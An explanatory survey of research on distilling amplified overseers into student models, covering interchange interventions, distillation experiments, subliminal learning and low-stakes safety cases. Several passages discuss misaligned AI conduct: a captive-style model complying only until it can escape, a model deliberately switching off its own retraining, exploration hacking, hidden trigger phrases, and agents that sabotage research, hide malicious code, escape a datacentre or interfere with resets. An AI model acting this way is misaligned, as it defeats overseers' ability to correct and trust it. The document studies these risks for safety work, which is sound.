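Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the student's answer is the one the algorithm predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% and an approximate one below that. To show the exact case, Geiger and colleagues built by hand a small network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether both pairs match or both differ. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs,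 but there are 6,561 ways to combine an input with one source of swapped states and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. In every case, the network behaved as the algorithm predicted.

A high score below 100% can be misleading. Suppose the four combinations of the engineer's two subanswers are equally common. Swapping the first subanswer between random patches changes her verdict only a quarter of the time, so a student in which h₁ did nothing would score 75%, provided it agreed with her on unaltered patches. If each subanswer were unfavourable for an independent 2.5% of patches, she would approve about 95% of them, and that student would also score about 95%. A fairer test would use the swaps that should change her verdict. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) observes that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate.

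### Limits on the matching

The definition also does not specify how developers may match subanswers to internal states. A single neuron often helps represent several things, so researchers usually look for combinations of neurons. They may then apply a mathematical map to the student's state, make the swap and transform the result back.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if these maps can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal states and that every output can be produced by some internal state. With student B, for example, a complex enough map could recover the text of the patch from B's early layers, work out the engineer's subanswers itself, and write back a state that makes B give the required verdict. B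 would then seem to have the engineer's reasons, although the map had supplied them.

They also showed this in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The algorithm identifies the person who is not giving the drink. Complex maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The maps also matched the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task.

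The usual safeguard is to allow only simple maps. For example, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) rotates the network's internal state and matches each variable to a linear part of the result. But there is strong evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways, which a simple map would miss. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. They did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, so a map's complexity may be informative.

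Ideally, developers would decide which maps between the student's internals and the overseer's reasoning to allow before they examine the student. They could also search for a map in an untrained network and in a student known to rely on different reasons. If either scores as well as the student being tested, the score is not evidence that the tested student shares the overseer's reasons.

### The same features

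Developers can test what a student responds to without examining its internals. They change one feature of a patch, such as its author or the library's publisher, and see whether the student's verdict changes when the engineer's would. Geiger and colleagues describe a benchmark that applies a similar test to models that predict star ratings from restaurant reviews. It measures how the quality of the food, service and ambiance, and the noise level, affect the prediction. In their terms, this test keeps only the feature and the output and ignores everything between them.

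A would do well on this test except where a change affects code beyond its reach. B would fail as soon as developers changed the author. C would pass until someone tried adding or removing its phrase, which nobody would have a reason to do.

Developers also have to describe the features at the right level of detail. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird learns to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, a student might reject libraries from one notorious fake publisher while the engineer rejects libraries from any publisher she can't identify. If every test used the notorious publisher, the two would appear to respond to the same feature.

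A table like Block's would pass every such test, because its verdict changes exactly when the engineer's does, whatever the change to the patch. Requiring sensitivity to the same features therefore adds nothing to strict worst-case agreement. But checking for it can add a good deal to random testing, because varying one feature at a time produces patches that rarely occur naturally, such as a dangerous patch from a trusted author.

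### The same aim

Christiano tells a story in which aliens breed humans to do mathematics. The humans solve every problem they are given, but perhaps only out of fear, and only until they see a way to escape. These motives might not appear in any of the steps that lead to an answer.

A frightened human held captive by aliens could prove a theorem in the same way as someone who loved mathematics. Both could use the same lemmas in the same order, and if the aliens could swap an intermediate result between two proofs, the rest of each proof would change as expected. The two people would reason about the mathematics in the same way but have different motives for doing it.

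We could add that reason to the algorithm as a variable for whether escape looks possible. The captive's rule would then be to solve the problem when escape looks impossible and do something else when it looks possible. But an interchange intervention can copy only states that some input has produced. If no test makes escape look possible, nobody will have recorded the state that reveals the difference. Developers might still find the check itself if Christiano is right that a model has to run such checks during training too.

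In a 2021 interview with AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want. Such a system can still fail to do it. A commenter on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* distinguishes between guaranteeing that a system does not optimise for bad outcomes and making it competent at producing good ones. He thinks the claim for iterated amplification is only that its competence will be good on average, and that no reasoner with limited resources can guarantee competence in the worst case.

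By this standard, A's mistakes matter little, since it would presumably reject the patch if someone showed it the flaw in the fourth file. B would still approve the patch if the author's record was good, but it may have the same aim as the engineer, since a lazy but well-meaning colleague might also rely on reputations. Whether C shares the engineer's aim depends on why it approves patches with its phrase, and we cannot tell that from its verdicts.

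But a student may have no aim at all. Block's machine has none, and A and B may have none either. Christiano called the alien example exotic and somewhat implausible, though he expected the same basic dynamic in messier, more practical cases. In *nicholas decker in hell*, a later parable on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a scholar punishes a captive for each bad thought and then declares the problem solved. Its author expects critics to object that AI systems won't want to get free as people do, and that their errors will be random and uncorrelated, like the faults of aeroplanes. If the critics are right, requiring the same aim is meaningless, and developers should worry about competence instead.

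"The same aim" is also ambiguous. The engineer wants safe code. One student might want that too, while another might aim only to give the answer the engineer would give, as a myopic model would. The two students would give the same verdict on most patches, but they could differ when she was about to make a mistake.

### How the standards relate

Strict worst-case agreement implies on-distribution agreement for every D, because a student that agrees with the overseer on every question agrees with her on any collection of questions. Agreement on a particular D doesn't imply strict worst-case agreement, as C shows. The milder standard, which only forbids catastrophes, doesn't imply on-distribution agreement, since a program that rejects every patch could meet it.

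If the match is exact, reaching the same conclusions in the same role implies strict agreement. Setting R = P in the formula above copies a state into the run it came from, which changes nothing. The formula then reduces to Student(P) = V(A₁(P), A₂(P)) for all P, so the student gives the same answer as the overseer on every patch.

Few real students will match the engineer's reasons exactly, and a looser match implies much less about whether their answers agree with hers. Suppose a student runs her checks but traces data through only one file. If 30% of patches need deeper tracing and a quarter of those are unsafe, the student wrongly approves 7.5% of all patches, while B is wrong on 0.1%. The student that shares her reasons therefore disagrees with her 75 times as often as B does, and any of its wrong approvals could be a disaster.

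| | On-distribution agreement | Strict worst-case agreement | Same conclusions in the same role | Same aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all the engineer's verdicts | yes | yes | no | no, it has none |
| Her checks, but only one file deep | no | no | roughly | could be |
| Captive who would escape if possible | yes | no | yes, while captive | no |
| Colleague with other methods and equal skill | nearly | no | no | yes |

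Causal abstraction also has an average form and a worst-case form. Interchange accuracy is an average over a collection of swaps, so C could score about 99.9999% when one swap in a million contains its phrase. Geiger and colleagues mention using the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead. They suggest that safety may call for perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input and less on others.

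### What shared reasons say about untested inputs

Pylyshyn describes a box that emits single and double electrical spikes. The double spike usually comes before the single one, but the order is reversed after two long-short pairs of pulses. Someone could observe the box for a long time and build a model that predicted this pattern perfectly. The box is sending English words in Morse code, where a single spike is *e*, a double spike is *i* and the two long-short pairs together are *c*. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box switched to German, the pattern would disappear and the model's predictions would be wrong.

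Someone who knew that the box sends Morse code could predict what would happen in German. Similarly, developers who know how a student reaches its verdicts may be able to predict how it will judge patches they have never tried. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that when several computational models of human thought fit the same behaviour, researchers need evidence about the brain to choose between them. Developers can gather this kind of evidence more easily than brain scientists can, because they can record and alter every number inside a student.

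Knowing the reasons also leaves less to test. If the student's verdict depended only on fifty yes-or-no findings, there would be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. That is still too many to try, but it's far fewer than 10²⁰⁰⁰ patches, and the rule for combining the findings may be simple. Swaps can also produce combinations that no test patch contained. If P and R each have one flaw, copying the flawed state from one into the other shows how the student would treat a patch with both.

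All this also assumes that whatever produced the student's answers in testing will also produce them on the new input. That assumption fails for C when its phrase appears, and for the captives when they see a way out. Even with evidence that the engineer's findings explain a student's verdicts on ordinary patches, something else could determine its verdicts on other patches. To rule this out, developers would need to examine the parts of the student that they hadn't matched to anything and show that those parts can never decide the verdict.

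Agreement also requires the student's findings to remain accurate. A might use the same process on a new patch and reach the wrong answer because the data passes through twelve files. Knowing A's reasons still helps, because developers can predict which patches it will get wrong and send those to the engineer. They would know only that B's errors depend on authors' records, and they might not know that there was anything to predict about C.

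The overseer's reasons may also change. When the engineer reviews a new kind of patch, she may ask a subquestion she has never asked before, such as whether a comment in the code is really an instruction to an AI reviewer. A student trained on her earlier verdicts may have no internal state that represents the answer, so it could share all her old reasons and still lack the one that now determines her verdict.

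## What experiments show about whether a student shares its teacher's process

No published study appears to have examined what happens inside a student distilled from an amplified overseer. Christiano and colleagues trained such students in 2018 but measured only their answers. The evidence comes from related cases, in which the teacher is usually a single model or a set of human labels and the tasks are mostly arithmetic, word puzzles and short texts.

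### A hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained parameters and were trained on the same examples, differing only in the order of those examples and the starting values of a small final layer. On new examples of the same kind, every copy's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

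A crude rule, that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear there, does well on many such examples. It correctly predicts that "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". But it fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words although neither follows from the other. On sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

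The trained copies were almost indistinguishable on ordinary questions, but some depended far more on word overlap than others. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the copies that relied on word overlap and the copies that did better lay in separate "basins", regions of good parameter values with worse values in between. If the engineer trained 100 students on the same verdicts, chance might decide which ended up like student A and which like student B.

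BERT is old and small, and its copies learned from human labels. *ReJump* (2025) maps the written reasoning of much larger models as a tree of partial solutions with jumps between them. It compared DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini Beta and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that models with similar final scores could reason quite differently. It also found that distilled models picked up their teachers' habits, such as exploring alternatives and checking results. These habits helped with a number puzzle that rewards exploration, but could make a model worse at ordinary maths problems than it was before distillation.

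Written reasoning can be copied without doing any work, however. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares two models that each receive a question X and produce a rationale R and an answer Y. In the first, R determines Y. In the second, X determines Y directly and R is only an accompaniment. The second model can reproduce the first one's questions, rationales and answers with exactly the same frequencies, so no amount of watching will distinguish them. Replacing the rationale with another one, r, will:

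- first model: P(Y | do(R = r), X) = P(Y | r);
- second model: P(Y | do(R = r), X) = P(Y | X).

If a student wrote out its review of a patch, an engineer could change "outside text cannot reach the query" to "outside text can reach the query" and see whether the verdict changed. A student that gives only a verdict has no written rationale to edit, so the engineer would have to look for the steps inside the model.

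### Slow procedures turned into single answers

In 2024 researchers ran an experiment close to amplification's copying step, using Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat as both teacher and student. The teacher followed a slow procedure, often involving several calls to the model, and the student was trained to give the procedure's final answer immediately.

One of the procedures resembles Amp(M) with a fixed program in place of the human. To judge which of two chatbot replies is better, it lists criteria, judges the replies on each criterion separately, and averages the scores. This takes five to six times as much computation as a direct judgement. The student wrote only four tokens, yet it agreed with human judges more often than the procedure did.

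A simpler task was to join the last letters of several words. The model got 30% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. The student, trained on answers that the rephrasing procedure gave consistently, got 98%. On at least 53.5% of all the test questions, then, the student was right and its teacher was wrong, so it was not a faithful copy. It had presumably learned to join letters. Training the model on its own direct answers, filtered for consistency in the same way, also raised its score, to 69.5%, so much of the improvement did not depend on rephrasing.

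Distillation failed on grade-school maths, where the teacher worked through each problem step by step. The failure suggests that a model can't always learn to compress a chain of dependent steps into one answer from the final results alone, though the researchers didn't look inside any of the students.

### Searching a student for its teacher's steps

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, gave the student more help. Their teacher was a GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps. They first trained a student to answer questions using some of the teacher's internal states. They then trained a second network, the emulator, to predict those states from the question alone. Finally, they joined the emulator to the student and trained the two together to give correct answers. These are the results for GPT-2 Medium:

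| Task | Trained on answers alone | Steps distilled into internal states | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| Five-digit multiplication | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| Grade-school maths | 17% | 22% | 44% |

GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers to GPT-2 Medium's 24, scored 97% on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit multiplication. This fits the argument that a student needs enough layers to carry out steps that depend on each other.

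The final round of training moved the student away from its teacher's steps. Deng and colleagues could translate the emulator's predictions into words. Before that round, the words resembled the steps that the teacher wrote, and the combined system got 9.4% of the maths problems right. Afterwards it got 21.9% right, but the words no longer made sense. When the researchers froze the emulator so that it kept predicting the teacher's states, accuracy reached only 13%. Holding the student to its teacher's internal states therefore lowered accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. The unfrozen emulator may still have represented the steps in a form that this translation couldn't recover.

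In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a student trained with a later version of the method, which starts with the written steps and removes a few at a time until only the question and answer remain. A two-layer network trained this way multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, while the same network trained without the steps scored below 1%.

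The successful network seems to work column by column. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. Bai and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple readout from the network's internal state, to recover column totals like these. The probe was much more accurate on the successful network than on the failed one. They also traced how the first layer stored products of pairs of digits and the second layer retrieved the ones needed.

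But the written steps had gone row by row. For 12 × 34, they would add 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. The student appears to have kept the digit products and rearranged them. A developer who searched only for 48 and 360 might wrongly conclude that the student had memorized a table of answers.

A probe can show that a value is present in a network but not that the network uses it. Bai and colleagues did show that the column totals are useful. A network they trained to predict the running totals as a side task learned to multiply perfectly without training on the written steps.

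Liang and Pan (2026) went further in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* by altering a student's internal states. They studied CODI, a method that trains one model in two modes. As the teacher, the model writes out its steps. As the student, it passes itself a fixed number of internal vectors (here six) instead of words, then answers. Training makes the student's internal state just before the answer resemble the teacher's.

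The task was to start with the first number, multiply the running result by each new number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. For 3, 7 and 4, the first step gives 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. The second gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39. A student that works like its teacher should represent 22 internally at some point.

The intermediate value was readable at all six vectors, and the student depended on it. When Liang and Pan copied in states from a problem with the same last number but a different intermediate value, the student's prediction changed. This interchange intervention worked mainly at the marker before the vectors and at the first two vectors. Swapping the value at later vectors had no effect, although it was still readable there. The last number, 4 in the example, bypassed the vectors and went straight to the answer. So the student had its teacher's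 intermediate result but combined it with the last input by a separate route.

With three operations, both intermediate values could still be found in the student. With four or more, only the last one or two could be read reliably. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information about earlier values each operation discards. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most differences between earlier values no longer affect the answer. A student can then often answer correctly without computing the early steps. When the divisor is prime, multiplying by any number that isn't a multiple of it discards no information. With prime divisors, the student's accuracy fell and its intermediate values became hard or impossible to find.

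The student therefore followed its teacher on short problems. On longer ones, it skipped steps where it could and did worse where it couldn't. It was a three-layer network trained on only one task, and the engineer's fifty subquestions form a much longer chain. If most of her findings rarely affect the verdict, we should expect a student to drop them.

Evidence from larger tasks is mixed. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that when a model answers a maths problem correctly, its hidden steps can contain the intermediate results. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) studied Coconut, a method that replaces written steps with hidden ones in stages, and concluded that the hidden steps mostly act as placeholders. It suggests that Coconut's gains may come from shortcuts.

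Developers can also train a student's hidden steps to resemble its teacher's. *LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) matches summary statistics of the teacher's and student's internal states as each works through a problem. On maths problems, the students were nearly as accurate as written reasoning. But the statistics describe the overall shape of the reasoning, so two students could match them equally well while using a particular conclusion in different ways.

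### Inside smaller copies of language models

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a six-layer student. Both models had to continue a sequence of numbers scattered among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Haskins and Adams measured how strongly each model preferred the correct next number to the last number in the prompt, then disabled one part of the model at a time.

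| What the disabled part does | Change in the teacher's preference | Change in the student's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Works out the next number | −35% | −78% |
| Detects similar items | −28% | no such part |

The student kept the teacher's main steps but lost its backups, so it depended more on single parts. It also merged the work of two of the teacher's blocks into one, and it lacked a block that had pushed the teacher towards the wrong answer. Haskins and Adams found the same greater dependence on single parts in the students of BERT and Llama 3.1. An engineer might find that such a student gives the same verdicts as its teacher on ordinary patches, but that an unusual patch which disrupts one part makes the whole student fail.

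Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how closely two models' internals match. It pairs each part of the teacher with the most similar part of the student, then averages

similarity × (1 − difference in influence)

over all the pairs, where influence means how much disabling the part harms performance. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 on the number task. However, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which is a student of a different teacher and has a different architecture, still scored 0.77. A score of 0.95 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Some of the similarity may also be inherited, since the developers of DistilBERT and of the Llama student built them from layers of their teachers before distillation began.

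How closely a student matched its teacher's performance was a poor guide to this score. On sequences of number words, BERT and its student were much closer in performance than GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, but their internals matched less well, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.94. Haskins and Adams also cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that ordinary distillation often leads students to rely on misleading correlations instead of their teachers' reasoning, as student B does.

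Research on distilled reasoning models has mostly compared students with the same models before distillation, which shows what distillation changed but not whether the students work like their teacher. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for directions in a model's internal state that correspond to habits such as self-reflection and checking a calculation. They found directions that only the distilled models had, and could use them to make a model overthink or reason more directly. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and from a version distilled from DeepSeek, and found that maths performance in both depended most on the early and middle layers. A student may thus keep much of its earlier organisation while learning to reason in its teacher's style.

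### Training for the same internals

If ordinary distillation doesn't reliably reproduce the teacher's process, developers can make the process part of the training target. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) does this with interchange interventions. Developers decide which groups of neurons in the student correspond to which groups in the teacher. In both models, they then replace a group's activations on one input with its activations on another, and train the student to match the teacher's resulting output. They add this objective to the usual ones, which compare the models' ordinary outputs and internal states.

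*Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains selected parts of a student to behave like the corresponding parts of its teacher. It reports that the student's mechanisms came to resemble the teacher's and that the student outperformed one trained only on the teacher's outputs. Sharing the teacher's process can therefore improve performance, at least when the student has enough capacity for it. Deng and colleagues' frozen emulator shows that sharing the process can also reduce performance.

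Part of an amplified overseer is a person, so developers can't train a student to match its neurons. They could instead train the student to match the verdicts the engineer gives when subanswers are swapped. Student B would fail at first, and training would push it to use her findings. Passing the same swaps would then be weak evidence of success because the student had been trained on them, so developers would need to hold back some subquestions for testing.

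### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student trained to copy its teacher's answers can also pick up traits that aren't visible in those answers. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. For example, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, a student trained on these numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, although the data never mentioned them.

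Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model, or nearly the same one. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and one small training step Δ gives the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's step is

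Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any inputs, however unrelated, therefore moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was. If the student starts from different parameters, Δ has no particular meaning for it and the argument fails.

It is still uncertain how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Its experiments use open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

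In amplification, a student may well start from the same base model as the assistants that helped produce its training data. A trait in those assistants could then pass to the student even if the engineer read and approved every answer. The risk is probably greater when H′, the model that imitates the engineer, writes the final answers than when she writes them herself.

### Abilities that a student does not inherit

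Distillation can also fail to transfer abilities that a teacher has but does not show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) began with models trained to suppress an ability, such as understanding Korean, while keeping their English. A little retraining often brings a suppressed ability back. They then trained randomly initialized students to match the suppressed teachers' outputs on both Korean and English text. The students behaved like their teachers, but the hidden ability mostly did not transfer, so retraining restored it much less easily than in the teachers. The study also compared the students with models that had never trained on the suppressed material.

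A student's failure to match its teacher's internals can make it safer. Suppose one of the engineer's assistants had a dormant response to a secret phrase. A student that started from random parameters and was trained on answers to patches that never contained the phrase would probably not learn the response. For the same reason, it would probably not learn a check that the engineer makes only on rare patches, if no training patch called for it.

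The student's starting point seems to matter in all these results. Subliminal learning requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, while Lee and colleagues' students began with random parameters. Earlier work on image classifiers found near-perfect copies only when students started close to their teachers. A developer who starts each student from scratch may prevent it from inheriting some unwanted traits, but also loses a likely way to get a student that works as its teacher does.

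### Several explanations for one network

All the studies of internals assume that researchers can identify the process a network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) challenges this assumption. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks and looked for explanations that passed strict causal tests. Many different circuits within one network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique. Sutter and colleagues similarly found that sufficiently complex maps can match almost any network to any algorithm.

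Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a student approves a patch only if outside text can't reach the query and the library comes from its usual publisher. One researcher might say the student checks whether both conditions hold, while another might say it counts flaws and approves if the count is zero. The two accounts use different intermediate values but predict the same verdict on every patch, so the engineer doesn't need to choose between them.

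The engineer also already has an explanation of the student to test, namely her own subquestions and the way she combines their answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined. If they are right, she can compare students A and B by how well her explanation fits each of them, even if other explanations fit them too.

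This reply works only if the matching rules are strict enough for B to fail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the usual restriction to linear maps and notes that researchers know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This gives the restriction some support. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store causal variables non-linearly, and some neuroscientists think that even linear maps are too permissive. The restriction is a reasonable assumption about how language models store information, but a student could be an exception.

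When two explanations do predict different verdicts, developers can look for a patch or a swap on which the predictions differ and try it. Méloux and colleagues could examine very small networks exhaustively. But in a large student, a great many explanations might fit every test so far, and their predictions might differ only on patches as rare as the ones that contain student C's phrase.

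## Safety arguments that rest on ordinary behavioural agreement

If a student's ordinary behaviour were enough to make it safe, developers would not need to know which explanation of its internals is right. Christiano has argued that ordinary behaviour is enough when no single mistake does much harm and training never stops. Cohen and Hutter have argued that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction.

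### When mistakes are cheap

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about average performance over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. He assumed low stakes so that he could work on finding a good training objective without also having to prevent rare disasters, and he did not claim that the world is like this.

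For a student that reviews patches, the argument needs three premises:

- no small number of wrong verdicts does irreversible harm;
- the overseer judges the student's verdicts well;
- developers keep retraining the student on the patches it actually meets.

If all three hold, on-distribution agreement is enough. D is then whatever patches arrive this week. When D changes, the student may do badly for a while, but it learns from the new patches. Suppose an attacker discovers student C's phrase. C approves the first few patches that contain it, the engineer finds and undoes the damage, and those patches go into the training data, so nobody needs to have known about the phrase beforehand.

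Christiano's formal version is a limit on regret, like those in online learning. Suppose the student makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the student answers y at step t and an aligned model makes every later decision. If yₜ is the student's answer and yₜ* is the aligned model's, the student's regret is

Σ [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)], summed over all T decisions.

Each term in this sum measures how much worse the outcome gets when one more of the aligned model's decisions is replaced with the student's. Let ρ be the most that a single replacement can worsen the outcome, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before the student has trained on a given one. Christiano aims to keep the regret within a constant multiple of ρk√T.

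Suppose a wrong verdict costs at most $100 to put right, k is 100, and the constant is 1. After a million patches, the bound is $10 million, or $10 per patch. After 100 million patches, it is $100 million, or $1 per patch. The average shrinks towards zero even though the total keeps growing. Over short periods the bound is useless, because for the first 10,000 patches it would allow every verdict to cost the full $100.

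The engineer can check only a random 1% of the patches. The expected total loss is then 100 times the loss on the patches she checks, but the student has fewer corrections to learn from, so it takes longer to adapt.

Whether such a bound holds for neural networks is uncertain. The proof for gradient descent covers only convex (bowl-shaped) losses, where training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano still expects something similar to hold. He argues that when training fails to find the best model, aligned and unaligned systems both perform worse, and that any satisfactory alignment method already requires showing that an aligned model is not much harder to find. He thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this expectation, and said he would revise it if new evidence went against it.

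### What retraining cannot correct

Retraining fixes only the mistakes that the overseer recognises. If the engineer approves a certain kind of bad patch, the student will learn to approve it too, and more data will make it do so more reliably. Christiano acknowledges that low stakes do not make this harmless. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still ruin that world piece by piece if people could not understand what each piece was doing.

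In amplification, a blind spot in M can both cause a bad verdict and hide the error from the engineer, who is supposed to catch it.

In an online discussion, Christiano described an exception to the premise about stakes. A model could fail in a way that would "dismantle the mechanism that was supposed to correct the failure". In his formula, such an error makes k infinite, because the student never trains on the decision that went wrong. He was not worried about a model that fails when its inputs change, since developers can retrain it.

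One error can be enough to end the student's retraining. Suppose one patch in a million would switch it off, and the student approves all such patches. The student could agree with the engineer on 99.9999% of patches, yet over a million patches there is a 63% chance that it approves at least one that switches off its retraining. In a benign failure the student would do this only by accident, but in a malign failure it might do so deliberately, which makes the average error rate an even worse guide to the danger.

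Splitting a large task into small decisions does not necessarily lower the stakes either. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that many small decisions may all go wrong in the same way. Christiano agreed that nobody can separate the risk of catastrophe from the rest of the work. If M is wrong about how a company's backups work, it may approve a hundred harmless-looking changes that together leave the company with no backups.

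### A safety case built on low stakes

Developers can also try to make the stakes low by restricting what a system can do. The UK AI Security Institute has explored this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre.

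The agent trains through debate and continues to do so while in use. The case for its safety rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher figure, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

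The second claim depends on a kind of fidelity to a full debate tree, which Buhl and colleagues imagine as containing every argument and counterargument, with a judge at the end of every branch. Running the full tree would take far too much computation, so a real debate follows a single path through it. The agent's answers have to match the full tree's, apart from small disturbances, and the full tree's answers have to be mostly true. As with HCH, nobody can consult the tree, but here the copy only has to be right on average.

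Even the full tree could give the wrong answer. A debater might use a word in different senses in two branches, and no judge would see both. Judges might also share a bias. A model stands in for the human judges during training, as H′ does for the engineer in amplification, so developers also need evidence that the model imitates the judges accurately.

To allow for errors that remain after training, Buhl and colleagues add a term to Christiano's bound. Up to constants, the total loss is at most

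ρk√T + ρε′T.

With the earlier figures and an ε′ of 1%, the two terms each reach $100 million after 100 million decisions. After that, the second term is larger, and it grows in proportion to T. A low-stakes system with a persistent error rate therefore keeps doing damage at a steady rate, however long it trains.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could and that the errors in one run can work together. They then ask how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes ten, and the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million.

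But errors may cluster. An agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same error rate, and would make enough errors for sabotage in 10% of its runs. Developers would need evidence that errors do not cluster, which is a stronger requirement than average agreement. The sketch includes some protection against a bad run. Before anyone uses a paper, a version of the agent trained as a checker debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time. Repeating the debate helps less if every debate misses the same flaw.

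The first claim also has a gap, because a model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule it out. Imitative amplification should be less vulnerable to this, because the overseer can show the student a good answer instead of waiting for the student to find one.

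They conclude that current techniques do not support a strong argument of this kind. A reviewer of Christiano's post was more optimistic and thought researchers could already consider low-stakes alignment solved, though without anything close to a formal proof. The sketch gives reasons to doubt this, since it leaves exploration hacking and systematic errors by human judges as open problems.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that AI alignment researchers more often write one after development to justify deployment. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it specifies the working environment and continued training as well as the finished model. However, it works through only one of the three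 threats it identifies, the production of false research.

### Agents with tools

A company can usually reverse a verdict on a patch, but it is much harder to reverse the actions of an agent that can merge the patch, run it and message other people. Retraining will not make a leaked password secret again or delete a copy of the agent from someone else's computer.

The other two threats that Buhl and colleagues identify are of this kind. The agent might hide malicious code in its output or escape from the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues keep the stakes low mainly by withholding tools. The agent in the datacentre has no outside connection, and a separate copy that talks to researchers cannot run code. The premise that the stakes are low then depends on the datacentre's security. An agent might also interfere with the reset, or continued training might make it capable of doing serious harm in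 fewer steps.

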